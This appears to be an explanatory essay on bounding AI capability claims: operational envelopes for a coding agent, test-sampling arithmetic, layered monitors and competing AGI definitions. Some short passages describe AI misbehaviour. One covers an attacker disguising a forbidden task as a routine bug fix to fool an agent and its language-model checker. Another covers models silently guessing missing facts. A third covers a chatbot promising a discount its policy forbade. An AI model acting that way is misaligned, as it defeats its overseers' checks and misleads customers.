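| Exclusions | Login and payment code, database changes, live customer data |
| Task distribution | The mix in 5,000 requests logged from March to May 2026 |
| Languages | Ten programming languages, including Python, Java and Rust; requests in English |
| Input conditions | A request with a failing test; a description alone; or a description with pasted error logs |
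| Tools | Editing files; editing and running tests; both plus package downloads; or all of these plus web search |
| Task length | Up to eight hours for a contractor new to the project, in five bands |
| Budget | One attempt, $5 and 45 minutes of machine time |
| Success criterion | A maintainer accepts the change after at most ten minutes of review |
| Reliability threshold | 80% over the whole mix, and at least 60% for each task type and each language |
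| Reference population | Contractors with three years' experience, who succeeded on 78% of the same mix |
| Default | Restrictive: anything not listed is outside |
| Response to an exit | The agent stops, leaves its work on a separate branch and explains why |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, harness or tools |

Without the additional 60% threshold, the agent could fail nearly every Rust task and still reach 80% overall if few customers use Rust.

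A restrictive default works here for programming languages because the harness can read a file's extension, but it would be impractical for the wording of customers' billing questions. The harness can also enforce most of the exclusions. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that the surrounding engineering imposes from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request. If the payment code is in a folder the agent has no permission to open, the exclusion holds even when the model makes a mistake.

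A limit on task length is harder to enforce, because no sensor can measure how long a contractor would have taken. The harness might use the number of files involved as a rough substitute, but some bugs that take eight hours to fix need only a one-line change. So the company can use task length to choose its tests and explain its results, but it can't reliably keep longer tasks out.

The expiry rule exists because a model can behave differently after an update, which its supplier might not announce. If the company rents the model from another developer, it would need a contract that fixes the version.

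### Twelve thousand combinations

The envelope allows 20 task types, 10 programming languages, 4 tool sets, 5 length bands and 3 input conditions, which makes 20 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 12,000 combinations. Suppose the company wants to know the success rate in each one to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of runs it needs per combination is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

where *p* is the success rate. This is largest when *p* is 50%, at about 96 runs. The full test would therefore take 12,000 × 96 = 1,152,000 runs.

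At up to $5 each, the runs could cost $5.8 million. The reviews would be a bigger problem, because at ten minutes per result they would take maintainers 192,000 hours, or more than 100 working years. The company would have to repeat the test after every update. Even then, the true success rate would lie outside the calculated range in about 600 combinations, because a 95% range excludes the true value about one time in 20.

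A higher success rate reduces the number of runs needed. At 90%, 35 runs per combination would be enough, but the total would still be 420,000. The company also doesn't know the rate before testing.

#### Sampling by expected use

A company can instead draw its test tasks in the proportions in which customers are likely to request them. The number of tasks needed to estimate the overall success rate then doesn't depend on the number of combinations. A random sample of 2,401 tasks gives that rate to within 2 points, with about 1/480 of the runs.

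Wiesbrock also gives a formula for deciding when to stop testing. Suppose the company promises a failure rate of at most 10% and expects the real rate to be 5%. If it accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an agent that is as good as expected and a 20% chance of passing one that fails 10% of the time, it needs 150 runs. A customer would probably prefer those risks reversed, which takes 184 runs.

Sampling in proportion to use, however, gives rare conditions few tests or none. If long Rust tasks make up 0.5% of requests, a sample of 2,401 tasks contains only about 12 of them, and the margin of error for that group could be 28 points. Most of the 12,000 combinations would not be tested.

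An average can also hide a serious failure in a large group. In Wiesbrock's example, the designers of a driverless train must ensure it misses a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about once in 100 million, so the system seems to meet the requirement even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the designers must show the system meets the requirement for each group separately.

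#### Covering pairs of conditions

Software testers often use pairwise testing. They assume that most problems arise from one condition or from two conditions together, so they choose a small set of tests in which every pair of conditions appears at least once. The coding agent has 200 pairs of task type and programming language, so the company needs to test at least 200 combinations. If it chooses them carefully, those 200 also include every other pair, such as Rust with the longest tasks or web search with pasted logs. At 96 runs each, that takes 19,200 runs, a sixtieth of the number needed to test every combination.

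Pairwise testing can miss problems that appear only when three conditions occur together. For example, the agent might run out of time only on long Rust tasks that require downloading packages. The envelope has 3,870 possible combinations of three conditions, and 200 tests can include at most 2,000 of them.

The success rate across the 200 combinations also isn't the rate customers will see, because a rare pairing counts as much as a common one. This is why Wiesbrock objects to using such tests as evidence of overall quality. The lack of weighting is helpful for finding weak spots, though.

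The company could therefore use both methods. It might run 2,401 tasks sampled by expected use to estimate the overall success rate, then try each of the 200 combinations ten times and investigate any with four or fewer successes. An agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would score that low by chance in about one of the 200 combinations. If its true success rate in some combination were only 20%, the test would flag that combination about 97% of the time. The whole plan takes 4,401 runs, at most about $22,000 in machine costs, and about 730 hours of review.

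### Noticing an envelope exit

A coding agent can detect some exits from its envelope as easily as a car can detect rain. The harness can check the programming language, the tools, the money spent and the folder the agent tries to open without understanding the request. Other conditions depend on what the request means, so the harness can't easily tell whether a request belongs to one of the 20 task types or whether the customer has forgotten to mention something important.

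*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to organise these checks for agents that use language models. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a result if its assumptions hold. The architecture has three layers of checks, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The paper's example is a care-home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m.

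- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the user layer checks whether the plan matches the instructions and the home's rules. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer then checks whether the robot may act in the world as it currently is. Staff have closed Room 15 for a medical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the ODD, so the layer allows the visit with a limit on speed.
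- While the robot moves, the functional layer keeps it from colliding with anything or pressing too hard. When the robot finds that somebody has rearranged the furniture in Room 18, this layer asks the others for a new plan.

The operational layer can also reduce the robot's freedom without stopping it. The researchers define an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may work before the next checkpoint. The coding agent might work alone for 45 minutes on its own branch but only suggest changes on a shared branch. If conditions leave the ODD, the layer restricts the plan, calls a person or brings the system to a minimal risk condition, as in driving.

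In this design, the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least the sum of their separate probabilities minus 2. If each layer meets its guarantee 99% of the time, all three guarantees hold together at least 97% of the time. At 90% each, the minimum falls to 70%. Bensalem and colleagues don't assume that the layers fail independently, which is sensible because several layers may use the same language model.

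No experiment has tested this proposal yet. Nobody can calculate the three probabilities from a language model's design, and estimating them from past runs is difficult because each step depends on the ones before it. The estimates also become invalid when a developer replaces the model, which supports the expiry rule in the coding agent's envelope.

#### Why text is harder than rain

A vehicle that handles rain of 2.3 mm/h will probably handle 2.4 mm/h, but the effects of small differences in text are harder to predict. A programmer's request to "delete the unused tests" is routine, but a request to "delete the unused test accounts" could lead the agent to destroy customer data. Conversely, two descriptions of the same bug may share almost no words.

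Bensalem and colleagues call for contracts that weaken gradually as conditions move away from the assumptions. This requires measuring how far the current situation is from the permitted ones, and they acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for the meanings that language models handle. Existing techniques can certify that a model tolerates small changes to the words, but not that two plans mean the same thing. Christensen and colleagues recommend graded warnings near the edge of an ODD, which depend on such a measure too.

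A standard alternative is to detect inputs that look unlike the training data. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this doesn't test whether an input is inside the envelope. A request to change payment code resembles the training data of a model trained on a lot of payment code, but it is still outside the agent's envelope. An unusual variable name may be unlike anything in the training data and make no difference.

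Text can also come from someone who wants to get past the check, whereas weather doesn't adapt to a car's sensors. An attacker may describe a forbidden job as a routine bug fix, and if the checker is another language model, the same description may fool both it and the agent.

#### Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

A system could use its own low confidence as a warning. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of tasks and partly carried over to new ones, but they were poorly calibrated on the new tasks, where a system most needs the warning.

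Abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, also varies greatly between models. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The two models gave almost the same number of correct answers, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But when GPT-5 thinking mini did answer, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It was much better at detecting its limits, although more than half of its answers were still wrong. Both models now have successors, and performance on factual questions is only a partial guide to whether an agent would detect that a software request is outside its envelope.

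The models that Laban and colleagues tested are closer to that situation, since they tended to guess missing details when they could have asked. An agent that does this won't report that a request lacks a necessary fact, so the harness would have to check for missing facts separately.

Such a check will sometimes stop the agent needlessly. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are outside the envelope, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the valid requests. It stops 45 requests correctly and about 48 by mistake, and misses 5. More than half of the alarms are false, and programmers may start to ignore them. A stricter monitor would miss fewer requests, but a larger share of its alarms would be false.

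The timing of an exit also matters. A self-driving car can usually detect the end of the freeway in advance, but a coding agent may discover after 40 minutes that fixing a seemingly simple bug requires a database change, which its envelope excludes. It can stop safely because its work is on a separate branch that nobody uses yet. An agent that has already emailed half of a company's customers can't unsend those emails, and stopping may leave things worse than finishing. Its developer would need to put a checkpoint before the first email, while all of the agent's work can still be undone.

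## Whether a claim of generality can have a boundary

The envelope for the invented coding agent excluded anything it didn't list. Someone who calls a system "general", however, means that it will also handle tasks nobody listed. Adding a list may mean the claim is no longer one of generality, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the claim without one.

Some researchers conclude that generality is always relative to a set of tasks. Others think a system can be called general without a list of tasks, much as people can. Several proposals in between set a boundary without listing permitted tasks.

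### Generality relative to a task mix

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the strictest view. He defines AGI as a predicate, which is a statement that becomes true or false once someone fills in its terms:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here *A* is the agent, *T* is the task family and μ is the task distribution. Π is a measure that scores the agent on each task, and *B* is the budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool calls. These terms cover most of a full capability claim. Majumdar leaves out the comparison with people because he thinks "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People differ so much, he argues, and each person does well mainly on tasks their surroundings prepared them for.

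The agent has to meet nine conditions, of which breadth is the central one. On a task τ drawn at random from the mix, the agent must reach a pass mark θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The tolerated failure rate is δ, so if δ is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of the tasks. The other eight conditions are about adapting during a task, learning from earlier tasks, combining skills, withstanding small changes to a task, pursuing goals, using tools, judging the chance of success and respecting constraints. Not all of them fit the idea of generality. For example, access to tools must raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount, so a system that already gets full marks without tools can't count as an AGI.

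Majumdar's relativity theorem holds that the same agent can be an AGI under one task mix and not under another. The proof uses one mix made up entirely of a task the agent does well and another made up entirely of a task it does badly. If the pass mark lies between the agent's two scores, the agent passes under the first mix and fails under the second.

This argument is too weak for such a strong conclusion, because nobody would call a single repeated task a test of generality. A calculator meets the breadth condition if every task is an addition. The proof also doesn't show that the agent meets the other conditions on its good task, such as learning from earlier tasks. But the conclusion doesn't depend on such extreme mixes. The billing assistant passed its 75% bar when four-fifths of the questions were in English and failed when one-fifth were, and a real supplier might have either mix.

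That example also shows that a claim of generality doesn't always depend on the mix of tasks, because the assistant would clear a bar of 55% on any mix of languages. In another theorem, Majumdar proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable mix equals its score on its worst task. "General under every mix" therefore has a clear meaning, which is that the agent does every task in the family well. Majumdar's verdict that such claims are "not false but undefined" is too strong, since this claim is clear but false of nearly every system and of every person. He sets this reading aside because one very hard new task would ruin any agent's score.

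A developer can also make a claim about a range of mixes, which Majumdar's definition allows. Suppose a coding agent fails on 30% of requests in Rust and 2% of all others, and the developer tolerates a 5% failure rate. If a share *r* of requests is in Rust, the failure rate is 2% + 28% × *r*, which stays within the limit as long as *r* is at most about 10.7%. The developer can then promise a failure rate of at most 5% to every customer below that share without knowing their exact mixes.

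### How small a shift breaks the claim

Majumdar's fragility theorem seems more worrying at first. It states that if an AGI fails at least one task, "arbitrarily small" changes to the task mix can make it no longer an AGI. If this were true, no developer could rely on a claim of generality for long, since the mix of requests is always changing slightly.

The proof replaces a share η of the mix with a task that the agent fails. The agent then fails on at least that share of tasks, so the proof works only if η is larger than δ, the failure rate that the breadth condition tolerates. If δ is 5%, a shift of 1% is not enough for this argument, so the claim that the shift can be "arbitrarily small" doesn't follow.

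A smaller shift can be enough if the agent already fails on some tasks. Let *p* be the share it fails on now, and let *w* be the share of new tasks, all of which it fails. The old tasks shrink to 1 − *w* of the total, so the new failure rate is *p* + *w*(1 − *p*). This exceeds δ when

w > (δ − p) / (1 − p)

| Current failure rate (p) | Share of new, failed tasks that uses up a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|
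| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 3.1% |
| 4% | 1.0% |
| 4.9% | 0.1% |

If the new tasks displace only tasks that the agent can do, the required shift is δ − *p*, which is 1 percentage point for an agent that fails on 4%. Either way, the shift becomes arbitrarily small only when the agent's failure rate is already at the limit δ.

A developer can use the corrected theorem to work out how much margin a claim needs. An agent with a 5% tolerance has to start with a failure rate of about 2% to stay within that tolerance after a 3% change in its customers' requests. An announcement that a system "meets the 95% bar" doesn't show whether it has this margin. A new kind of request could easily reach 1% of the total, for instance if customers started to photograph their bills instead of typing.

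Majumdar also argues that no agent can be robust to every change in how a task looks. His proof assumes that 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if δ is zero. An agent still meets the robustness condition if a rewording hurts its performance on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%.

Majumdar's last main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI by inspecting its code. He argues that this follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a procedure for every non-trivial property of what programs do. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and his agents have a fixed budget, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies. Even if it does, a customer needs to know about only one agent, and can estimate its failure rate by testing it on a random sample of tasks. Majumdar infers from his result that a system can't certify its own generality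 and that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". The second conclusion seems fair for predictions that name no tasks, but not for those that specify a test in advance.

### Measures that include every environment

One way to avoid choosing a list is to include everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure adds up an agent's results over all environments that a computer could simulate:

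intelligence = sum over all environments *e* of 2^(−K(e)) × V(e)

*V(e)* is the agent's expected result in environment *e*, and *K(e)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *e*. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the total.

The weights serve as a task distribution, and they depend on the programming language used to measure the shortest program. In one language, a board game might take 10 bits and a conversation 13 (real descriptions would be far longer), so the game would count eight times as much. In a language built for describing conversations, the lengths could be reversed, and an agent that only plays the game would drop from a high score to a low one. Bennett (2025), in the short survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reports that the right choice of language can make any agent optimal on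 this measure. Nobody can calculate the shortest program exactly, although researchers have built working approximations.

François Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence rates how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a stated scope of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge and practice. Users must name the scope, so a system can be rated highly intelligent over board games and much less so over conversations. This agrees with Majumdar's view, although Chollet emphasizes learning.

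Bennett objects to both measures because they rate software on its own. A program's results also depend on the hardware that runs it and on the surroundings that determine success, much as a model's score depends on its harness. He prefers a comparison without weights, in which system A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some others too. Nobody could manipulate this ranking by choosing how to weight the tasks, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. For example, GPT-5 Pro solved some maths problems in one harness that it didn't solve in another, and vice versa, so neither combination of model and harness is more adaptable than the other.

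### When the remaining failures stop mattering

In the preprint *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) think that testing a system's generality doesn't require a complete list of tasks, because nobody could write down everything a sufficiently general intelligence can do. They want a "living benchmark" with an agreed way to keep adding new tasks. If a system passes the majority of the tasks at some level, including new ones that testers add, people can assume for practical purposes that it has that level of generality. It might still fail some test, but at some point the failures nobody has found are "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant".

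People infer each other's general abilities from limited evidence. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the licence then covers mountain passes, night driving and cities the learner has never visited. Under J3016, a driving system below Level 5 is instead limited to an operational design domain.

The strength of the argument depends on where the new tasks come from. If testers draw them at random from the work people actually do, 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the system fails on less than about 1% of that work, though a system handling a million requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. If testers instead invent tasks similar to the ones they already have, even a long series of passes may be weak evidence about other tasks.

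The two tests of paid work from 2025 show how this can go wrong. Testers who had kept adding documents, spreadsheets and presentations in the style of GDPval would have seen AI approach parity with professionals, but missed the animation and architecture projects that AI agents failed in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are ordinary jobs, not specialised or atypical ones. Failures can also be common overall even when each kind is rare. A thousand kinds of task that each make up 0.01% of the work add up to 10% of it.

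Whether a task is "atypical" depends on the mix of tasks being considered. A request in Telugu is atypical in Ohio but routine in Hyderabad, and an attacker will deliberately look for atypical requests. Morris and colleagues therefore still rely on Majumdar's μ, but they replace a precise mix with a rough idea of what people usually do, which is enough for many purposes.

The argument also applies only to failures that nobody has found. A system that passes the majority of a benchmark's tasks may fail as many as 49 in 100, and testers know which ones. The argument doesn't make those failures irrelevant, and a developer could publish them.

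Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the essential property of AGI, and these models could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of task, handle several types of input and output, work in multiple languages and learn new tasks from a few examples.

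Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to do its tasks well, and that a model that writes code or does maths without being reliably correct isn't general enough. The objection seems right, because breadth alone is easy to achieve. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, would respond to any topic. But the models of 2023 did far better than ELIZA on most topics, so the dispute is about how well a system must perform to count as general.

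### The standard people apply to people

The best-known recent argument that AGI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in February. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego, where the four researchers work, they first rule out conditions that people don't meet either, such as knowing everything or being able to do every cognitive task. They also argue that general intelligence needn't resemble the human kind, exceed it or have a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

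What remains is breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. The four researchers then look for evidence at three levels of difficulty:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another team at the university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
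- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models meet the first two levels. People infer general intelligence in one another from evidence like this, so Chen and colleagues think people should do the same for language models. They answer the objection that models make things up by arguing that people have false memories and cognitive biases and still count as intelligent.

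The reply is a good answer to the view that a single error disqualifies a system. It is less useful for judging how often errors occur and what kind they are, which matters to anyone who relies on the system.

A more serious difficulty is that the same evidence supports different conclusions about a person and a model. Human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also follow a film, remember yesterday's conversation and notice that a client asked for eight minutes of animation. We know this from experience with other people, so we don't need to test it. Models have won such medals and then failed at tasks that look much easier, so a few impressive results are weaker evidence of a model's untested abilities than of a person's. More testing could overcome this, but it would have to include ordinary tasks as well as difficult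 ones.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing, and suggests that the question itself is the bigger problem. The difference between the terms affects the boundary. Most people have general intelligence but can do only a few of the jobs in an economy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard no individual meets. Chen and colleagues think such economic standards distort the debate, since profitability is a possible result of intelligence and not part of its definition. They may well be right that AGI is here by their definition, but an employer who reads "AGI" in the charter's sense would wrongly conclude that AI now outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

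Their argument also supports the other side on one point. If a person can be generally intelligent without being able to read Polish or fly a plane, then "general" does not mean "without limits", and a developer can state limits and still use the word.

### Borrowing the boundary from people

A claim of generality can be limited to what a person can do, without listing everything it covers. Level 5 driving automation works like this, since the car may stop wherever a typically skilled driver would have to. A similar claim for an office assistant might be that it does any task a typical graduate could finish at a computer in one working day, in English. Most readers could decide whether a given task falls within that limit.

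*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities. It bases its test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century from patterns in the results of many ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and divides these into narrower ones. AI systems take tests adapted from those for people, and their results make up an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

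Aguilera Briones rates this approach highly for its precise reference group and its long history of test construction. But even with an established theory, someone had to choose how to adapt the tests for machines, how much each ability counts and what score to require. Systems from 2024 and 2025 have a "jagged" profile under this approach, with high scores for knowledge and serious gaps elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. They don't pass, because a system has to match the adult on the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall, though far smarter at some specific tasks.

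*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same theory but argues that a severe weakness in one ability should lower the total more than it would in an average. It combines the ability scores using a range of exponents to show how quickly the total falls as strong abilities make up less for weak ones. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, an exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as the exponent falls further, the total approaches the score of the weakest ability. The paper justifies this partly on the grounds that a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble in many areas of life. That may not carry over to AI, since a model that can't form long-term memories can still translate letters well.

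A boundary based on what people can do is vaguer for cognitive tasks than for driving. Licensed drivers all do roughly the same task, but a well-educated adult in Warsaw reads Polish and one in Lima probably doesn't. The boundary also depends on whether a system is compared with one person or with the best-suited person for each task. Morris et al. compare it with skilled adults, so it has to match lawyers on contracts, nurses on dosages and translators on Urdu, which no single human could do. Hendrycks et al. and Chen et al. compare it with individuals, which requires much less breadth of professional skill.

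Tests made for people have another weakness when used to assess machines. Psychologists design them to show differences between people, so they tend to leave out tasks that almost every adult can do, and models sometimes fail unexpectedly on those tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether each traditional test is suitable before using it on a machine.

### Listing the exceptions

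A developer can also keep the claim broad and list the exceptions, for example by saying that the assistant does any desk work except video editing, 3D design and live telephone calls. This is a permissive default in ASAM's sense, so anything not on the list is inside the claim. The claim is still general because it covers tasks nobody has mentioned.

The usual scales of generality already have boundaries. Morris and colleagues define general systems by their range of "non-physical tasks" because robots lag behind software. They also think that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. That single exclusion removes cooking, nursing care, building and most repair work. The length of a developer's list of exclusions is therefore a poor measure of how much it excludes, since leaving out twenty obscure file formats may matter less than leaving out physical tasks.

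An exception also has to describe tasks that people can recognise in advance. "No video longer than one minute" meets this test because a customer can check the length before sending the job. "Everything except the tasks it fails" does not, and it is true of any system, including a pocket calculator. "Everything except work that needs judgment" is only slightly better, because a developer could put almost any failure into that category afterwards.

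Testers could still refute such a claim in the way Morris and colleagues suggest, by finding several ordinary tasks outside the list that the system can't do. If outsiders found that the assistant couldn't reconcile two bank statements, the developer would have to fix the fault, add an exception or withdraw the claim. If the list kept growing, everyone could see that the system was less general than its developer had thought.

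The disadvantage of a permissive default is that the developer has to know its system's failures before its customers do. An unexpected failure on an unlisted task counts against the claim under a permissive default, but not under a restrictive one. A cautious developer would probably respond with sweeping exceptions. The permissive default is also more dangerous, because people will use the system on tasks that no one has tested. Khlaaf, who wanted a separate risk assessment for each application, would presumably reject it for a hospital.

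### Grades of generality

Someone who finds "general" too absolute can treat generality as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, they base these levels on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered, and they object that the Levels of AGI present generality as binary. The criticism applies to the Levels of AGI matrix, which has only two columns, narrow and general. But in their text, Morris and colleagues describe generality as a range and expect superhuman systems to be broader than lower levels of AGI.

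Grades work better than a two-way split between narrow and general for systems that are neither. An assistant that handles law, accounting and correspondence, for example, is more general than a chess program and less general than a person. Grades also make it natural to state a system's limits, since only the top grade could be free of them.

But two agents with the same grade may have mastered entirely different tasks, just as the campus shuttle and the freeway feature are both Level 4 driving systems. Like any count of domains, the grade also depends on how someone divides the work.

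*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids part of this problem by attaching its levels to named tests, grouped into families such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. In each family, an agent gets the score of its worst group of tests under fixed resources. To reach a level, it has to pass a threshold in every family and lose no more than a stated amount when testers alter the tests. Only the weakest result counts, so there is no task mix to choose. Anyone with the tests could check the claim, but it doesn't cover tasks outside them, so it is a claim of generality only to the extent that the tests are a good sample of everything else. The level labelled "AGI" also requires sustained self-improvement, which is a different property from breadth.

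### Reliability instead of a list

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to measure how generally and reliably models perform instead of asking whether they are intelligent. They define generality as a model's expected score over a "task environment" *Q*. The definition includes no fixed list of tasks and does not assume that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the results.

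They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for ball games. The first trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second tries to give a robot a general "athletic intelligence", but no single set of qualities suits all three games. The third trains a robot on the whole environment of handball, badminton and polo, and it plays them all. But the third engineer also worked from a list of games, which happened to include polo, and this robot might do as badly at water polo as the first did at polo. *Q* is a task distribution like Majumdar's μ. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample has to be representative of some larger set of tasks.

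Their treatment of reliability is more promising. They point out that two models with the same average can be very different, for instance if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they plot success against task difficulty and calculate the curve's spread *S*, which is large when successes lie far apart in difficulty. They define generality as 1/*S*.

This formula can give the wrong ranking for two hypothetical systems that each succeed on everything up to some difficulty and fail on everything beyond it.

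| System | Succeeds up to difficulty | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Y | 4 | 2.31 | 0.43 |

Y can do everything X can do and much more, but its generality score under the formula is about a third of X's. If a system succeeds at every task up to difficulty *H* and fails at every harder one, the spread is the square root of *H*³/12, so the spread always grows with the system's ability.

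The curve is still useful without the formula. A developer could claim that its assistant succeeds on 90% of tasks up to difficulty 3 in any field. The boundary then depends on difficulty, not subject, so the claim covers fields that nobody has listed. The claim needs a difficulty scale that works for AI as well as for people, such as the demand ratings of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks gives stronger evidence about new ones than testing on a single task. This is right, but they overstate how much additional questions help. Part of the uncertainty comes from testing only some kinds of task, and more questions of the same kinds don't reduce it. If a system's success rate varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a random sample of 10 kinds gives an average with a standard error of at least 6.3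 points, however many questions each contains. With 100 kinds, the minimum falls to 2 points. A developer who wants to make a claim about unlisted tasks should therefore use its testing budget to cover more kinds of task.

### Claiming the ability to learn

The last alternative is to make the claim about the ability to learn. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defined AGI in 2015 as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human. Morris and colleagues discuss his definition and agree that learning new skills is a prerequisite for generality. Chollet's measure is also about acquiring skills, and Bennett sets the standard at a human scientist, who has to plan useful experiments and learn from the results.

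On this view, a developer doesn't need to list the tasks a system can do today, because the claim is about tasks the system hasn't encountered. Testers can check the claim by inventing new tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its games.

Learning still happens under conditions, and a claim has to state them. A new employee might learn to process insurance claims from a manual, a week of practice and help from a colleague. Anyone who says that an AI system "can learn the job" should say whether it gets the manual, how many worked examples it sees, whether anyone corrects it and how much computing it may use. Majumdar's condition on adaptivity includes a limit on practice. It also matters whether the system retains what it learned, since otherwise it would have to study the manual again every morning, which a person wouldn't.

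The range of things to learn needs a limit too. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Majumdar cites, show that if every possible relation between inputs and outputs is equally likely, all learners perform equally well on average. Most of those relations are noise that nobody wants to learn, but the theorems still imply that a good learner succeeds because its assumptions suit the tasks it meets. "As broad a range as a human" is a sensible limit, though it again leaves open which human.

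An office assistant might therefore carry any of these five claims:

| Boundary | What the developer could claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | Does any desk task that a typical graduate could finish in a day, in English | Several ordinary desk tasks that graduates finish and the assistant doesn't |
| Exceptions | Does any desk task except video editing, 3D design and live calls | Frequent failures on spreadsheets |
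| Grade | Works at a professional standard in 16 of 20 named fields | A retest in which it passes 15 |
| Difficulty | Succeeds on 90% of tasks up to difficulty 3 in any field | One field in which it often fails easy tasks |
| Learning | Learns a new office procedure from the manual and 20 examples | Several procedures that clerks learn this way and the assistant doesn't |

Only the grade depends entirely on a list. The other four are predictions about tasks that nobody has named, and each can turn out to be false. They would all still need a harness, a budget and a reliability threshold.

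### Generality against realism

A broad claim may be well defined and still be of little use to the system's buyer. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests meant to measure general capabilities neither capture general competence nor predict how well a model will do in a particular application. The paper asks whether generality and ecological validity, meaning resemblance to real use, are fundamentally in tension.

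Saxon and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada customer service chatbot that promised a customer a discount for bereaved travellers that the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian court held the airline liable. They presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and they note that GPT-3.5 was close to the best available on a huge collection of general tests. One could blame the failure on poor rule-following or a lack of common sense, depending on the chatbot's instructions. They think no score for either ability would have predicted it, but a developer who had gone through the airline's policy line by line could have found it.

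They make the same point with the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. It is faster than chimpanzees, and than one researcher's four-year-old daughter, at solving certain puzzles about the best order in which to take food. A robot that replaced the wrasse would have to be excellent at choosing which fish to clean first, but it wouldn't need to be able to do school mathematics.

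Saxon and colleagues therefore recommend abandoning general measures when deciding whether to deploy a model. Experts in each field would write down the rules a good system must follow, and software would generate new test cases from them. For the airline, another language model could play a child making prank calls, a customer who struggles with technology, someone trying to trick the chatbot into giving a large discount, and a panicked traveller stranded at an airport. A program would then check the chatbot's replies against the airline's policy.

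This would serve the airline better than any claim of generality, but it doesn't help people who have to judge a model before they know its uses, such as a government preparing for its effects or a company choosing one model for 50 departments. They need a broad claim, even if it is rough.

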